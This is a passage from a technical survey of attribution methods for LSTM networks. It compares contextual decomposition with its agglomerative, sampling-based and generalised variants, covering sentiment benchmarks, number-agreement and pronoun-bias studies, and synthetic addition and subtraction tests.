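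The negation test is more convincing. A fixed list of word scores cannot pass it, because the interactions would all be zero. An LSTM that classifies negated phrases correctly must combine the words non-additively, and CD's interactions have the expected sign. But Murdoch and colleagues chose the examples by human labels rather than by the LSTM's predictions. The splitting rule also affects how much of the reversal appears in the interaction and how much in the score of "not", as the worked example showed.

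In his thesis, Murdoch calls validation a recurring challenge and says that each new method required a new evaluation scheme. This makes it hard to tell how much of a method's success comes from a test that happens to suit it.

### Agglomerative contextual decomposition

A sentence of 20 words contains 210 runs of consecutive words, too many to read through. In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which selects a few of these runs and arranges them in a hierarchy. They also extended CD to other kinds of network, including the convolutional networks used for images.

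Their first version carried over the 2018 rules, but it performed poorly on large image networks, so they changed two of them. The first change concerns the ReLU, an activation function common in image networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. ACD computes the phrase part as if nothing else were present and gives whatever is left to the remainder:

$$
\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta).
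$$

Suppose the phrase part is 2 and the remainder is −3, so the output is 0. The new rule gives 2 to the phrase and −2 to the remainder, whereas averaging over both orders would give 1 and −1.

The second change concerns the bias of an ordinary layer with weights $W$. CD kept the bias separate at first, but ACD divides it in proportion to the size of the two inputs:

$$
\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b.
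$$

Singh and colleagues report that the two changes made the image explanations less noisy and prevented extremely large scores, but had little effect on their Treebank model.

To build the hierarchy, ACD first scores every word separately. It selects the highest-scoring words, using a cut-off that Singh and colleagues set at 90% for text, and forms new candidates by adding one neighbouring word to each. It ranks these candidates by how much the added word changes the score, selects the top ones, and repeats the process until it has used every word. In a toy example, "very" and "good" first combine into a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" then makes the whole phrase negative.

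The hierarchy can help locate an error. In one misclassified review, ACD gave a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to a longer phrase saying that the cast could not lift the film out of the ordinary. Both scores were sensible, but the score for the two phrases combined was wrongly positive. Singh and colleagues concluded that the LSTM had learned a mistaken interaction between the phrases.

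### Human experiments with ACD

Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class to use explanations to tell a good model from a damaged one. For the Treebank, they made the damaged model by shuffling 25% of the LSTM's weights, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed explanations from both models for two sentences. Each model classified a different sentence correctly and got the other wrong, so the students could not identify the better model from the predictions alone.

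Each student made 36 comparisons, three for each combination of four explanation methods and three datasets. On the Treebank, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, students did better than chance only with ACD, and its leads over the other methods were not significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

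This is better evidence of faithfulness than a list of sensible phrases, because a method that ignored the network would produce the same explanation for both models. But the evidence is limited. On the Treebank, eleven students answered three questions per method, for a total of 33 answers each, and all the students saw the same three sets of examples. The comparison also doesn't show that the hierarchy helped on text, since plain CD did about as well.

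The students also ranked the methods by how much each made them trust the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on the Treebank and ImageNet, with an average rank of 3.5 on ImageNet, where 4 was best. However, an explanation can inspire trust by looking reasonable, even if it doesn't match what the network computes.

Zhang and Nie (2020), in *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*, examined the hierarchies themselves. They trained two Treebank LSTMs, with 50 and 500 memory cells, ran a simplified version of ACD on sentences of under 20 words, and compared the resulting trees with a grammatical parser's. The similarity was 29.7% for the smaller LSTM and 30.2% for the larger, against 27.6% for random trees. They then trained new networks that combine words in the order given by a tree. The better type of network classified 78.1%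 of sentences correctly with the parser's trees, but only 63.3% and 58.0% with the ACD trees.

Zhang and Nie concluded that the ACD trees are not equivalent to the LSTM's own computation. This is right, because an LSTM reads from left to right, so in "not very good" it never joins "very good" before it has read "not". The hierarchy arranges CD scores for a reader, and its levels do not correspond to steps inside the network. Zhang and Nie's results don't quite establish the conclusion, though, because an LSTM need not follow grammar, and a tree that is bad for training a new network could still describe one that is already trained.

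### Should a phrase's score depend on its neighbours?

Murdoch and colleagues describe the phrase part as the contribution made solely by the phrase. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), Jin, Wei and colleagues argue that if this were true, the phrase's score would stay the same when the surrounding words changed.

Jin and colleagues start from interaction scores, which follow game theory's measure of the gain from joining two groups of players. Subtracting the scores of "not" and "interesting" from the score of the pair makes sense only if the score of "interesting" does not already include an effect of "not". Occlusion fails this condition because removing "interesting" from "not interesting" makes the text less negative, which gives the word a negative score. Jin and colleagues therefore require that a phrase have the same score in every sentence, which they call context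 independence, and that its score not be just the sum of its words' scores.

CD meets the second requirement but not the first. One of the two terms in the phrase's share of a gate is

$$
\tfrac12\big[\sigma(p+r+b) - \sigma(r+b)\big],
$$

where $p$, $r$ and $b$ are the inputs from the phrase, everything else and the bias. The input $r$ includes $V\gamma_{t-1}$, which comes from the remainder of the previous hidden state. So $\gamma$ affects the phrase's share of the gate, which becomes part of $\beta$ and carries over to the next step. The candidate value and the final tanh work the same way. In the running example, "good" gets a share of 0.664 of the candidate in "very good" but 0.482 in "not good", although its own input is 0.8 both times.

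Context also enters through the output gate, which CD does not split. ACD's ReLU rule removes $\gamma$ from the activation step, but its bias rule still uses $\gamma$. If $W\beta$ is 1 and $W\gamma$ is 3, the phrase gets a quarter of the bias. If $W\gamma$ falls to 1, the phrase gets half.

### Sampling the context

Jin and colleagues define the context-independent importance of a phrase as the effect of removing it, averaged over all sentences that contain it. Many phrases are rare, so the researchers generate contexts instead of searching for them. They train a language model on the same texts and use it to replace the words next to the phrase with plausible alternatives. In their experiments, they replaced ten words and drew 20 samples for each phrase.

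Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies this idea to the whole network. For each sampled context, it runs the network once with the phrase and once with padding in its place, and then averages the differences in the output:

$$
\mathrm{SOC}(\text{phrase}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[s(\text{phrase in context } k) - s(\text{padding in context } k)\Big],
$$

where $s$ is the logit and $K$ is the number of samples. It works on any model that accepts text.

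Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the idea at every activation inside the network. The program first runs the network on the sampled contexts and records the total input $z$ that reaches each activation. If the phrase supplies $p$ of that input, its share is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(z) - \sigma(z - p)\big],
$$

which is the average drop in the activation when the phrase's input disappears. CD averages over two cases, one with the other words absent and one with the actual other words. SCD averages over many sentences that might have contained the phrase.

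For example, suppose that "not" comes before "good" in one sampled context out of ten, and that the other nine are like "very", which added nothing to the candidate. The drop is 0.301 after "not" and 0.664 otherwise, so the share of "good" is 0.628. SCD uses this figure for both "very good" and "not good". In "not good", the remainder is then −1.232, because the two parts must add up to the candidate value of −0.604.

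SCD also changes how the network's products are split. For a product of two quantities with phrase parts $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and remainders $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the new phrase part is

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta_1+\gamma_1)(\beta_2+\gamma_2) - \gamma_1\gamma_2\big] = \beta_1\beta_2 + \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma_2] + \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma_1].
$$

CD puts the products of the phrase with other words into the remainder. SCD instead gives the phrase the average value of those products over the sampled contexts.

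### Results on LSTMs

Jin and colleagues reused the test of correlation with regression coefficients on the Treebank and Yelp, and added TACRED, a dataset in which the model has to name the relation between two people or things in a sentence. For the Treebank, they also compared phrase scores with human sentiment ratings of the same phrases, and they had not used those ratings in training. In the table, GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with Shapley values. "Phrase alone" feeds the network only the phrase and uses the output as the phrase's score. "Training-data average" is a version of context-independent importance that uses real occurrences instead of sampled ones.

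| Method | Treebank words | Treebank phrases | Yelp words | TACRED words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.694 | 0.576 |
| Phrase alone | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.791 | 0.577 |
| GradSHAP | 0.702 | 0.540 | 0.739 | 0.665 |
| CD | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.745 | 0.651 |
| ACD | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.502 | 0.029 |
| Training-data average | 0.727 | 0.496 | 0.909 | 0.766 |
| SCD | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.779 | 0.682 |
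| SOC | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.768 | 0.735 |

SCD beat CD in every column, and SOC beat ordinary occlusion. In a separate test on TACRED, human raters ranked SCD's explanations of the LSTM as more trustworthy than those of CD or of the phrase alone (p < 10⁻⁶).

CD's correlations differ greatly from those in the 2018 paper, which were 0.758 on the Treebank and 0.520 on Yelp. The LSTMs and regressions were different, so these correlations are only useful for ranking methods within one experiment.

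The very low scores for ACD are also surprising because Singh and colleagues saw little difference between the old and new rules on the Treebank. The two groups may not have used the same method. Jin and colleagues describe ACD as replacing the activation rule with $\beta' = \sigma(\beta)$ in general. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, give that rule only for the ReLU and refer readers to the 2018 CD paper for sigmoid and tanh. The difference is serious for a sigmoid gate because σ(0) is 0.5, so a phrase with no input to the gate would still get a share of 0.5.

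Arras and colleagues raised a deeper problem with the comparison with CD. The regression gives each word one coefficient for all sentences, which favors methods that give a word nearly the same score in every sentence. The best word scores in all three datasets came from averaging over the training data. On Yelp, feeding the network a single word on its own did better than SCD or SOC.

Jin and colleagues also averaged each word's scores over the 2,210 Treebank test sentences before comparing them with the regression. This raised CD's correlation from 0.623 to 0.696 and SCD's from 0.715 to 0.735, shrinking the gap between them from 0.092 to 0.039. More than half of the original gap was therefore due to variation in a word's score from one sentence to another. The benchmark counts all such variation as error, although some of it may reflect what the LSTM did with the word in each sentence.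 For phrases, averaging left the gap almost unchanged at 0.091, perhaps because few long phrases occur more than once.

Jin and colleagues showed that sampling contexts is safer than using none. They trained another LSTM on the original reviews plus single words with inverted labels, so that "good" alone counted as negative. It classified full reviews as accurately as before. For scores obtained by feeding it text in isolation, the correlation fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. The isolated scores were in a sense correct, because the network did treat "good" alone as negative, but they were useless for explaining what it did with sentences.

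### Where context independence stops making sense

Context independence is a reasonable requirement if we want to know how a phrase generally affects a model's predictions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement makes their task a "global explanation problem", which concerns the model's average behaviour. They argue that such averages can still explain single predictions once a hierarchy shows how the phrases combine.

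What a memory cell retains from a word depends on the words that follow. In "dull start but superb ending", the cell kept −0.087 from "dull", but it would have kept −0.394 if the forget gate had stayed open at "but". A fixed score for "dull" must therefore be wrong in at least one of these cases. If the gate closed this way in one context in ten and stayed open in the rest, the average amount retained would be −0.363, more than four times the amount retained in this sentence. More samples would make the average more precise but would not bring it closer to −0.087.

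SCD does improve on CD in estimating how much of a phrase's content remains in the cell. In the earlier example with a forget gate of 0.90 and a bias of 1, CD attributed to the phrase only 4% of its original content after ten steps, although the cell still held 35%. Under SCD's product rule, the content of a phrase that does not influence the forget gate is multiplied by the gate's average value in the sampled contexts. If that average is 0.90, SCD also gives 35%.

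That is a good estimate of how long the cell usually keeps such content. But if one of those ten words lowers the gate to 0.20 in a particular review, the cell keeps only 7.7% of the phrase's content. SCD still gives 35%, because it has replaced that word with others. CD still gives 4%, because its multiplier depends on the bias and not on the later word's effect on the gate. The retention factor gives 7.7%, because it uses the gates the network computed for that review.

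## Choosing which interactions belong to a phrase

Contextual decomposition (CD) excludes from a phrase's contribution any cross-term in which another word supplies a factor. For this reason, it attributed only 4% of a phrase's content to the phrase in a cell that still held 35% of that content.

One remedy is to average over sampled contexts, as Jin and colleagues did. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) instead introduced generalised contextual decomposition (GCD), which keeps CD's recursion but lets the user choose which products count towards the phrase part.

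### The fifteen cross-terms

GCD first assigns the current word to the phrase or to the rest. Each gate then has three shares, from the phrase, the bias and the other words. The forget gate multiplies old content that has two shares, one from the phrase and one from everything else, which gives six cross-terms. The input gate multiplies a candidate value that also has three shares, which gives nine more.

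| Gate share | What it multiplies | Original CD | GCD's default set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget: phrase | phrase's old content | phrase | phrase |
| Forget: bias | phrase's old content | phrase | phrase |
| Forget: other words | phrase's old content | remainder | **phrase** |
| Forget: any of the three | other old content | remainder | remainder |
| Input: phrase | candidate: phrase | phrase | phrase |
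| Input: phrase | candidate: bias | phrase | phrase |
| Input: bias | candidate: phrase | phrase | phrase |
| Input: other words | candidate: phrase | remainder | **phrase** |
| Input: bias | candidate: bias | remainder | **phrase, while the network reads it** |
| Input: other words | candidate: bias | remainder | remainder |
| Input: any of the three | candidate: other words | remainder | remainder |

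The original method assigns five of the fifteen interactions to the phrase. The default set, which Jumelet and colleagues call IN, adds the three in bold.

Jumelet and colleagues justify their choice with an example from grammar. In "the boys near the car greet", a network that predicts the next word must store the information that "boys" is plural until the verb. The correct form of the verb depends only on the subject, but when the network should use this information depends on the words in between. Original CD puts those words' effect on the stored information into the remainder, and so loses information that came from the subject. Jumelet and colleagues also reject the opposite extreme, in which a phrase gets every product it takes part in, because the phrase would then get credit for another word's content merely for helping to open a gate.

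### All credit to the signal

The rule for deciding which mixed products to include comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score of one class and passes that amount, called relevance, backwards through the network to the input. Each unit passes on as much relevance as it receives, apart from what the biases absorb. For a weighted sum, LRP gives each input a share in proportion to what it added. This way of dividing relevance doesn't apply to products, and an LSTM computes three kinds of product at every step.

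Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a rule for a product $z = z_g z_s$ of a gate $z_g$ and a signal $z_s$, the value that the gate scales:

$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_z.$$

All the relevance goes to the signal and none to the gate. The argument for this is that the gate has already had its effect, because a nearly shut gate makes the product small, so little relevance reaches it.

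Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add a mathematical argument for giving the gate no credit. A write has the form $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ now stand for the inputs to the two functions. A sigmoid never reaches 0, so the product is 0 only if $z_s$ is 0. They take the nearest such point, which leaves the gate unchanged, and use the slopes there to make a linear approximation of the product. The slope with respect to $z_g$ contains the factor tanh(0), which is 0, so the gate gets nothing. The signal's term only approximately equals the product, because tanh is curved. In the "not good" example, the term would be 0.900 × −0.7 = −0.63, while the actual write was −0.544. The two would be equal if the network used a straight line in place of tanh.

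The baseline in this argument keeps the gate at its actual value and removes only the signal. It corresponds to the baseline (1, 0) in the earlier example of $x_1x_2$, where the second input got all the credit. A baseline with the gate at rest is equally possible, and would give some of the credit to the gate.

Applied to the cell state, the rule gives a familiar result. Let the final cell value $c_T$ have relevance $k c_T$ for some constant $k$. Since $c_T = f_T c_{T-1} + i_T g_T$, the last write gets $k\,i_T g_T$ and the old memory gets $k f_T c_{T-1}$, none of which goes to the forget gate. Repeating this step backwards gives the write at step $t$ a relevance of

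$$k\Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\Big) i_t g_t = k\,e_{t,T}.$$

These are the retained writes of the 2017 decomposition. In this derivation, Arras and colleagues assume that candidate values depend only on the current input. In a standard LSTM, LRP then divides each candidate value between the current word and the previous hidden state.

### What the new phrase part measures

GCD applies the same rule going forwards. If the signal comes from the phrase and other words supply the gate share, the product goes to the phrase. If the phrase supplies the gate share and other words the signal, it goes to the remainder. In the notation used earlier for the shares, the new phrase part of the cell is

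$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_t^c ={}& (f_t^p + f_t^b + f_t^r)\odot\beta_{t-1}^c + (i_t^p + i_t^b + i_t^r)\odot g_t^p\\
&+ i_t^p\odot g_t^b + \mathbf{1}_{q\le t\le r}\; i_t^b\odot g_t^b ,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{q\le t\le r}$ is 1 at steps inside the phrase and 0 elsewhere. The three shares of a gate add up to the whole gate, so this simplifies to

$$\beta_t^c = f_t\odot\beta_{t-1}^c + i_t\odot g_t^p + i_t^p\odot g_t^b + \mathbf{1}_{q\le t\le r}\; i_t^b\odot g_t^b.$$

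The phrase part now passes through the whole forget gate. Unrolling the recursion as for the cell state gives

$$\beta_T^c = \sum_{t=q}^{T}\Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\Big)\odot\Big[i_t\odot g_t^p + i_t^p\odot g_t^b + \mathbf{1}_{q\le t\le r}\; i_t^b\odot g_t^b\Big].$$

The product of forget gates is the retention factor from the 2017 method. That method multiplies it by the whole write $i_t \odot g_t$, whereas GCD multiplies it by only the phrase's share of the write, since activation splitting still divides each candidate value among its sources. The sum continues past the end of the phrase because the phrase can contribute to later writes through the hidden state.

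This change corrects the earlier errors in measuring retention. With a forget gate of 0.90 and a bias of 1, the phrase part keeps 35% of its content after ten steps, the same as the cell. In "dull start but superb ending", the phrase part of "dull" is −0.087, which is the amount retained. Original CD gave −0.171.

The drawback of GCD is that it loses some interactions. In "not good", the original CD counted one cross-term, −0.184, as an interaction between the two words, whereas GCD attributes it to "not", which supplied the signal.

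| Phrase | Phrase part, original CD | Phrase part, GCD |
|---|---|---|
| not | −0.794 | −0.978 |
| good | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| not good | −0.544 | −0.544 |
| Interaction | −0.184 | 0 |

The word "but" again gets no credit for erasing "dull", either alone or as part of "dull start but". GCD's default set therefore captures more about which words' content is in the cell and less about which words kept it there or removed it.

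The correction also applies only to the cell state. For the hidden state, Jumelet and colleagues print an equation that omits the tanh and splits the output gate, which Murdoch and colleagues had left whole. The phrase gets only the shares of the gate that come from the phrase and the bias. If the words before the verb open the output gate, this equation removes their share from the subject's contribution, even though the correction was made because of the timing of the output.

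### The number-agreement study

Jumelet and colleagues applied GCD to a next-word prediction language model from *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018). The model has two LSTM layers of 650 units each and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Its training text came from an English Wikipedia sample of 90 million words and punctuation marks. The best English models of this type had a perplexity of about 52.

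In the number-agreement task, the model reads a sentence up to the verb. It passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct verb form, such as "greet" after "the boys", than to the other form. Gulordava and colleagues also used meaningless sentences, in which the model could not rely on typical word combinations. Their English LSTMs were right on 74% of these, compared with 81% of the original sentences.

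The test sentences for GCD came from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019). The paper filled fixed templates with words from short lists, making 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural. The simplest template has the verb directly after the subject, as in "the boy greets the guy". The others put a phrase between the subject and the verb, with either a noun ("the boy near the car greets") or a name ("the boy near Pat greets").

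Jumelet and colleagues compared the whole model's choice of verb with the choice that each part of its score would make:

- *Subject only* uses the subject's phrase part under the default set.
- *Biases only* puts every word in the remainder and keeps the contributions of the biases and the initial states.
- *Subject without biases* removes every product with a bias share from the subject's phrase part.

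The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The figures in brackets exclude the output layer's bias for each word.

| Sentences | Subject | Noun in between | Whole model | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | singular | – | 100 | 73.3 (91.3) | 97.3 (100) | 69.7 (86.3) |
| Simple | plural | – | 100 | 100 (100) | 32.7 (7.7) | 100 (100) |
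| With noun | singular | singular | 99.2 | 93.0 (99.7) | 99.8 (99.8) | 72.7 (88.7) |
| With noun | singular | plural | 87.2 | 90.3 (99.3) | 98.8 (99.8) | 60.5 (83.5) |
| With noun | plural | singular | 92.0 | 100 (100) | 0.0 (0.0) | 100 (100) |
| With noun | plural | plural | 99.0 | 100 (99.3) | 7.0 (0.5) | 99.8 (100) |
| With name | singular | name | 99.3 | 97.7 (91.3) | 99.4 (100) | 76.2 (90.9) |
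| With name | plural | name | 68.9 | 98.3 (98.2) | 1.3 (0.0) | 99.9 (99.9) |

The biases produce the singular verb almost every time, whether the subject is singular or plural. A plural subject's contribution is enough by itself to produce the plural verb. When a name comes between a plural subject and its verb, using only the subject's contribution raises accuracy from 68.9% to 98.3%. For singular subjects, doing this can lower accuracy, most clearly in the simple sentences, where accuracy falls from 100% to 73.3%.

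Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to the singular. Its weights favor singular verbs whatever the subject is, and it predicts a plural only given enough evidence for one.

Without the output layer's bias (the figures in brackets), the subject alone favours the singular verb in 99.7% and 99.3% of the singular sentences with a noun in between. This suggests that singular subjects do carry information about number, but that it isn't always strong enough to outweigh the output layer's bias, which is on average higher for plural verbs. The biases inside the LSTM provide the remaining support for the singular verb.

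The opposing biases are odd because the plural forms occurred more than five times as often as the singular ones in the training text. Lakretz and colleagues point out that the English plural verb form is also the infinitive, so a model that relied on word frequency would favour the plural. Perhaps the LSTM's own biases partly correct this preference where a verb should follow a noun, but the experiment does not test this.

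"Biases only" also differs slightly from what the network would do without a sentence, because the gates that carry these contributions forward still have values computed from the actual words, and the initial states come from running the network on a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker. "Subject only" is not a run of the network on the subject alone either, so the results depend on GCD having divided the score correctly. The evidence for a default would be stronger if changing the biases themselves shifted the predictions in the same way.

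### He and she

Jumelet and colleagues then looked at pronouns in sentences such as "the father likes the woman, because he/she", with 500 sentences for each combination of genders. Either pronoun can be correct, so they measured how often the model preferred "he" and which words contributed to that preference.

The model preferred "he" in every sentence with two men and in 1.2% of sentences with two women. With one of each, it favoured the subject's gender, choosing "he" in 58.6% of sentences when the subject was male and 37.0% when the subject was female. In a second set of sentences, jobs with a stereotyped gender replaced words like "father". Even when both jobs were stereotypically female, such as nurse and housekeeper, the model chose "he" in 84.6% of sentences.

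The biases alone always gave "he" a higher score than "she". This is partly due to the output layer's bias, which is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". That difference makes "he" about five times as likely, all else being equal. Without the output layer's bias, the remaining biases still scored "he" higher in 92–98% of the sentences with unambiguous words.

In the sentences with two women, the subject's contribution favoured "he" in 77.2% of cases with the output layer's bias and in 0.8% without it. A word like "woman" therefore pushes the model towards "she", but often not enough to outweigh the bias. In sentences with two stereotypically female jobs, the subject's contribution favoured "he" in 75.6% of cases even without the bias, so these words usually didn't push the model towards "she".

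The default pronoun, "he", was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text, but the default verb form was the less frequent one. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that frequency does not directly determine the default.

### How the ordering rule changes the results

After reviewers had read the paper, Jumelet and colleagues discovered that their numbers depended heavily on where the bias comes in the order used to divide an activation among its inputs. Murdoch and colleagues had always put it first. Jumelet and colleagues object that the bias then gets the same share however large the other inputs are, and that this share tends to be too big. They switched to averaging over all orders and published both sets of results.

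| Sentences (subject, noun in between) | Subject only: bias first | Subject only: all orders | Subject without biases: bias first | Subject without biases: all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular | 100 | 73.3 | 7.7 | 69.7 |
| Simple, plural | 100 | 100 | 65.7 | 100 |
| Singular, singular | 91.2 | 93.0 | 14.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 91.7 | 90.3 | 14.3 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 100 | 100 | 82.7 | 100 |
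| Plural, plural | 99.8 | 100 | 81.0 | 99.8 |

For simple singular sentences, the accuracy of the subject without biases is 7.7% under the bias-first rule and 69.7% under the other. Both rules use the same network, sentences and set of cross-terms. It is unclear whether the bias-first results include the output layer's bias. If they don't, the 7.7% should be compared with 86.3%, which makes the gap larger.

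The ordering rule matters most when the bias products are left out, because it determines how much of each gate is left out with them. In the earlier example of a gate with a bias of 1 and an input of 1.2, the input's share was 0.169 with the bias first and 0.219 with both orders averaged. If this is a forget gate and the input comes from other words, then after three steps the phrase part without bias products keeps 0.5% of its content under the first rule and 1.0% under the second, while the cell itself keeps 73%. Leaving out the bias products therefore removes most of the memory under either rule, and how much remains depends on small differences in the shares.

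This problem affects the default set less, because the shares of the forget gate add up to the whole gate again, however the ordering rule divided them. Most of the subject-only results change by only a few points, but accuracy on the simple singular sentences drops from 100% to 73.3%. This is probably because the default set attributes products of two biases to the subject, and these products carry some of the preference for the singular. Putting the bias first makes them larger.

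Both rules produce parts that add up to the same logit, so completeness is no help in choosing between them. A published CD score therefore means little without the ordering rule, the set of cross-terms and the treatment of the output layer's bias. For example, a reader could conclude from the bias-first results that singular subjects almost never lead to a singular verb without the biases, and from the other results that they usually do.

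A comparison that holds under both rules deserves more trust. Removing the biases hurts singular sentences much more than plural ones under both rules, which supports the finding that singular predictions depend more on the biases, though the size of that dependence differs between them.

The rule for products is also a choice. *MambaLRP* (2024), a version of LRP for a newer kind of sequence model, gives half of the relevance to each factor of a gated product. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of LRP on number agreement in Transformers, one that gives all the credit to the signal and one that divides it equally. They measured how high each version ranked the subject among the words, with 1 meaning always first. Giving all the credit to the signal did better on the small GPT-2 model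 (0.706 against 0.634), but equal division did much better on a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters (0.814 against 0.533). The two versions also differ in how they treat the attention weights, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results varied between model families. Their test also assumes that the subject is the correct explanation for the verb. If GCD's account of the singular default is right, that assumption can be wrong even when the model chooses the correct verb.

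### Extension to a model with attention

Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, extended GCD to the SHA-RNN, which combines LSTM layers with an attention layer that gives direct access to earlier states. They checked whether a subject contributed more to the matching verb form than to the other form. In the English SHA-RNN this was true for only 2.3–15.7% of plural subjects, although the model chose the right verb for 66–99% of them. Kersten and colleagues found no matching preference for the singular in the model's accuracy and left the cause open. Their new rules for softmax and layer normalisation may be partly responsible. They apply softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, to the phrase part alone and assign the difference from the full output to the remainder. A phrase that contributes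 nothing to the scores therefore still gets an equal positive weight at every position. They treat layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread, in nearly the same way. Normalising the phrase part alone gives the same result whether the phrase contributed a little or a hundred times as much, so the size of the contribution is lost.

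## Tests on networks whose correct explanation is known

No one knows how much a word truly contributes to an LSTM's classification of a review, so researchers have also tested explanation methods in cases where the correct explanation is known. Some trained LSTMs on arithmetic, where each number's contribution to the answer is known. Contextual decomposition (CD) did very well on addition and badly on subtraction. Yiding Hao set the weights of LSTMs by hand, so that the purpose of every gate was clear in advance, but did not test CD.

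### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. The input at each step has two coordinates, one of which is always zero. The numbers to use are in the top row, and those in the bottom row are distractors:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 0.6 & 0\\ 0 & 0.7 & 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}
$$

For this input, the correct answer is 1.4 in the addition task and 0.2 in the subtraction task. In subtraction, the first number contributes 0.8, the second −0.6, and the distractors nothing. Arras and colleagues avoided separate marker symbols because it is unclear how much credit a marker should get. Using sums and differences also avoids the problem of how to divide credit between the factors of a product.

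Each LSTM had a single memory cell and 17 parameters. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps and the test sequences 13 or 14. For each task, Arras and colleagues kept 50 LSTMs with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁴. About half of the addition runs and a third of the subtraction runs reached this level.

They then computed a score for every step and measured the correlation between each of the two relevant numbers and its score. They also measured the two numbers' share of the total absolute score. A perfect method would get correlations of 100% for both numbers on addition, 100% and −100% on subtraction, and a share of 100% on both tasks. The table gives averages over the 50 networks, in per cent. It includes two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one that assigns all the relevance of a gated product to the signal and one that divides it equally between signal and gate.

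| Method | Addition: first number | Addition: second number | Addition: share | Subtraction: first number | Subtraction: second number | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| LRP, equal division | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
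| CD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

CD was almost perfect on addition. On subtraction, however, its score for the first number tended to fall as that number increased, even though a larger first number raises the answer. The results also varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 39 points for the first number and 29 for the second.

The two CD scores also did not add up to the network's output; their sum had a mean squared error of 0.05. Scoring both numbers zero would have given a slightly lower error of about 0.042, the variance of the difference between two numbers drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.

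These figures come from a corrected version of the CD code. Arras and colleagues changed the line that determines where a phrase ends, which consistently improved CD's results.

### Saturated gates and lost products

Arras and colleagues suggest that CD may fail on subtraction because saturation makes its division of the gates inaccurate. A sigmoid or tanh is saturated when its input is so large, in either direction, that a small change in the input hardly affects the output. The shares from activation splitting add up to the gate's value however saturated it is, so saturation can distort how CD divides the credit but not the total.

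A second explanation can be inferred from CD's recursion, but no one has tested it on the trained networks. In subtraction, what the network writes for a number depends on whether another number came before it. CD puts products of different inputs' shares in the remainder, so it can lose much of what each number contributed.

The following one-unit LSTM, built for illustration, solves the subtraction task. Let $p$ be the top-row number and $q$ the bottom-row number at each step:

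$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(1 - 20p + 20q)\\
i_t &= \sigma(-1 + 20p - 20q)\\
g_t &= \tanh(-0.1p - h_{t-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

The output gate is always open, and the output weight is 10. A distractor opens the forget gate and shuts the input gate, so the cell keeps its content. A top-row number shuts the forget gate and opens the input gate, so the network replaces the content with the new candidate value. At the first number, 0.8, the network stores about −0.08 in the cell. At the second number, the candidate is tanh(−0.06 + 0.08), or about 0.02, and the output is 0.2.

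The table shows the scores calculated from the methods' formulas for this network, with cell values multiplied by 10 to make them comparable with the output.

| Step | Input | Cell after the step | Correct contribution | Retained write | CD | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top row, 0.8 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| 2 | distractor, 0.7 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 3 | top row, 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.20 | −0.28 | 0.57 |
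| 4 | distractor, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

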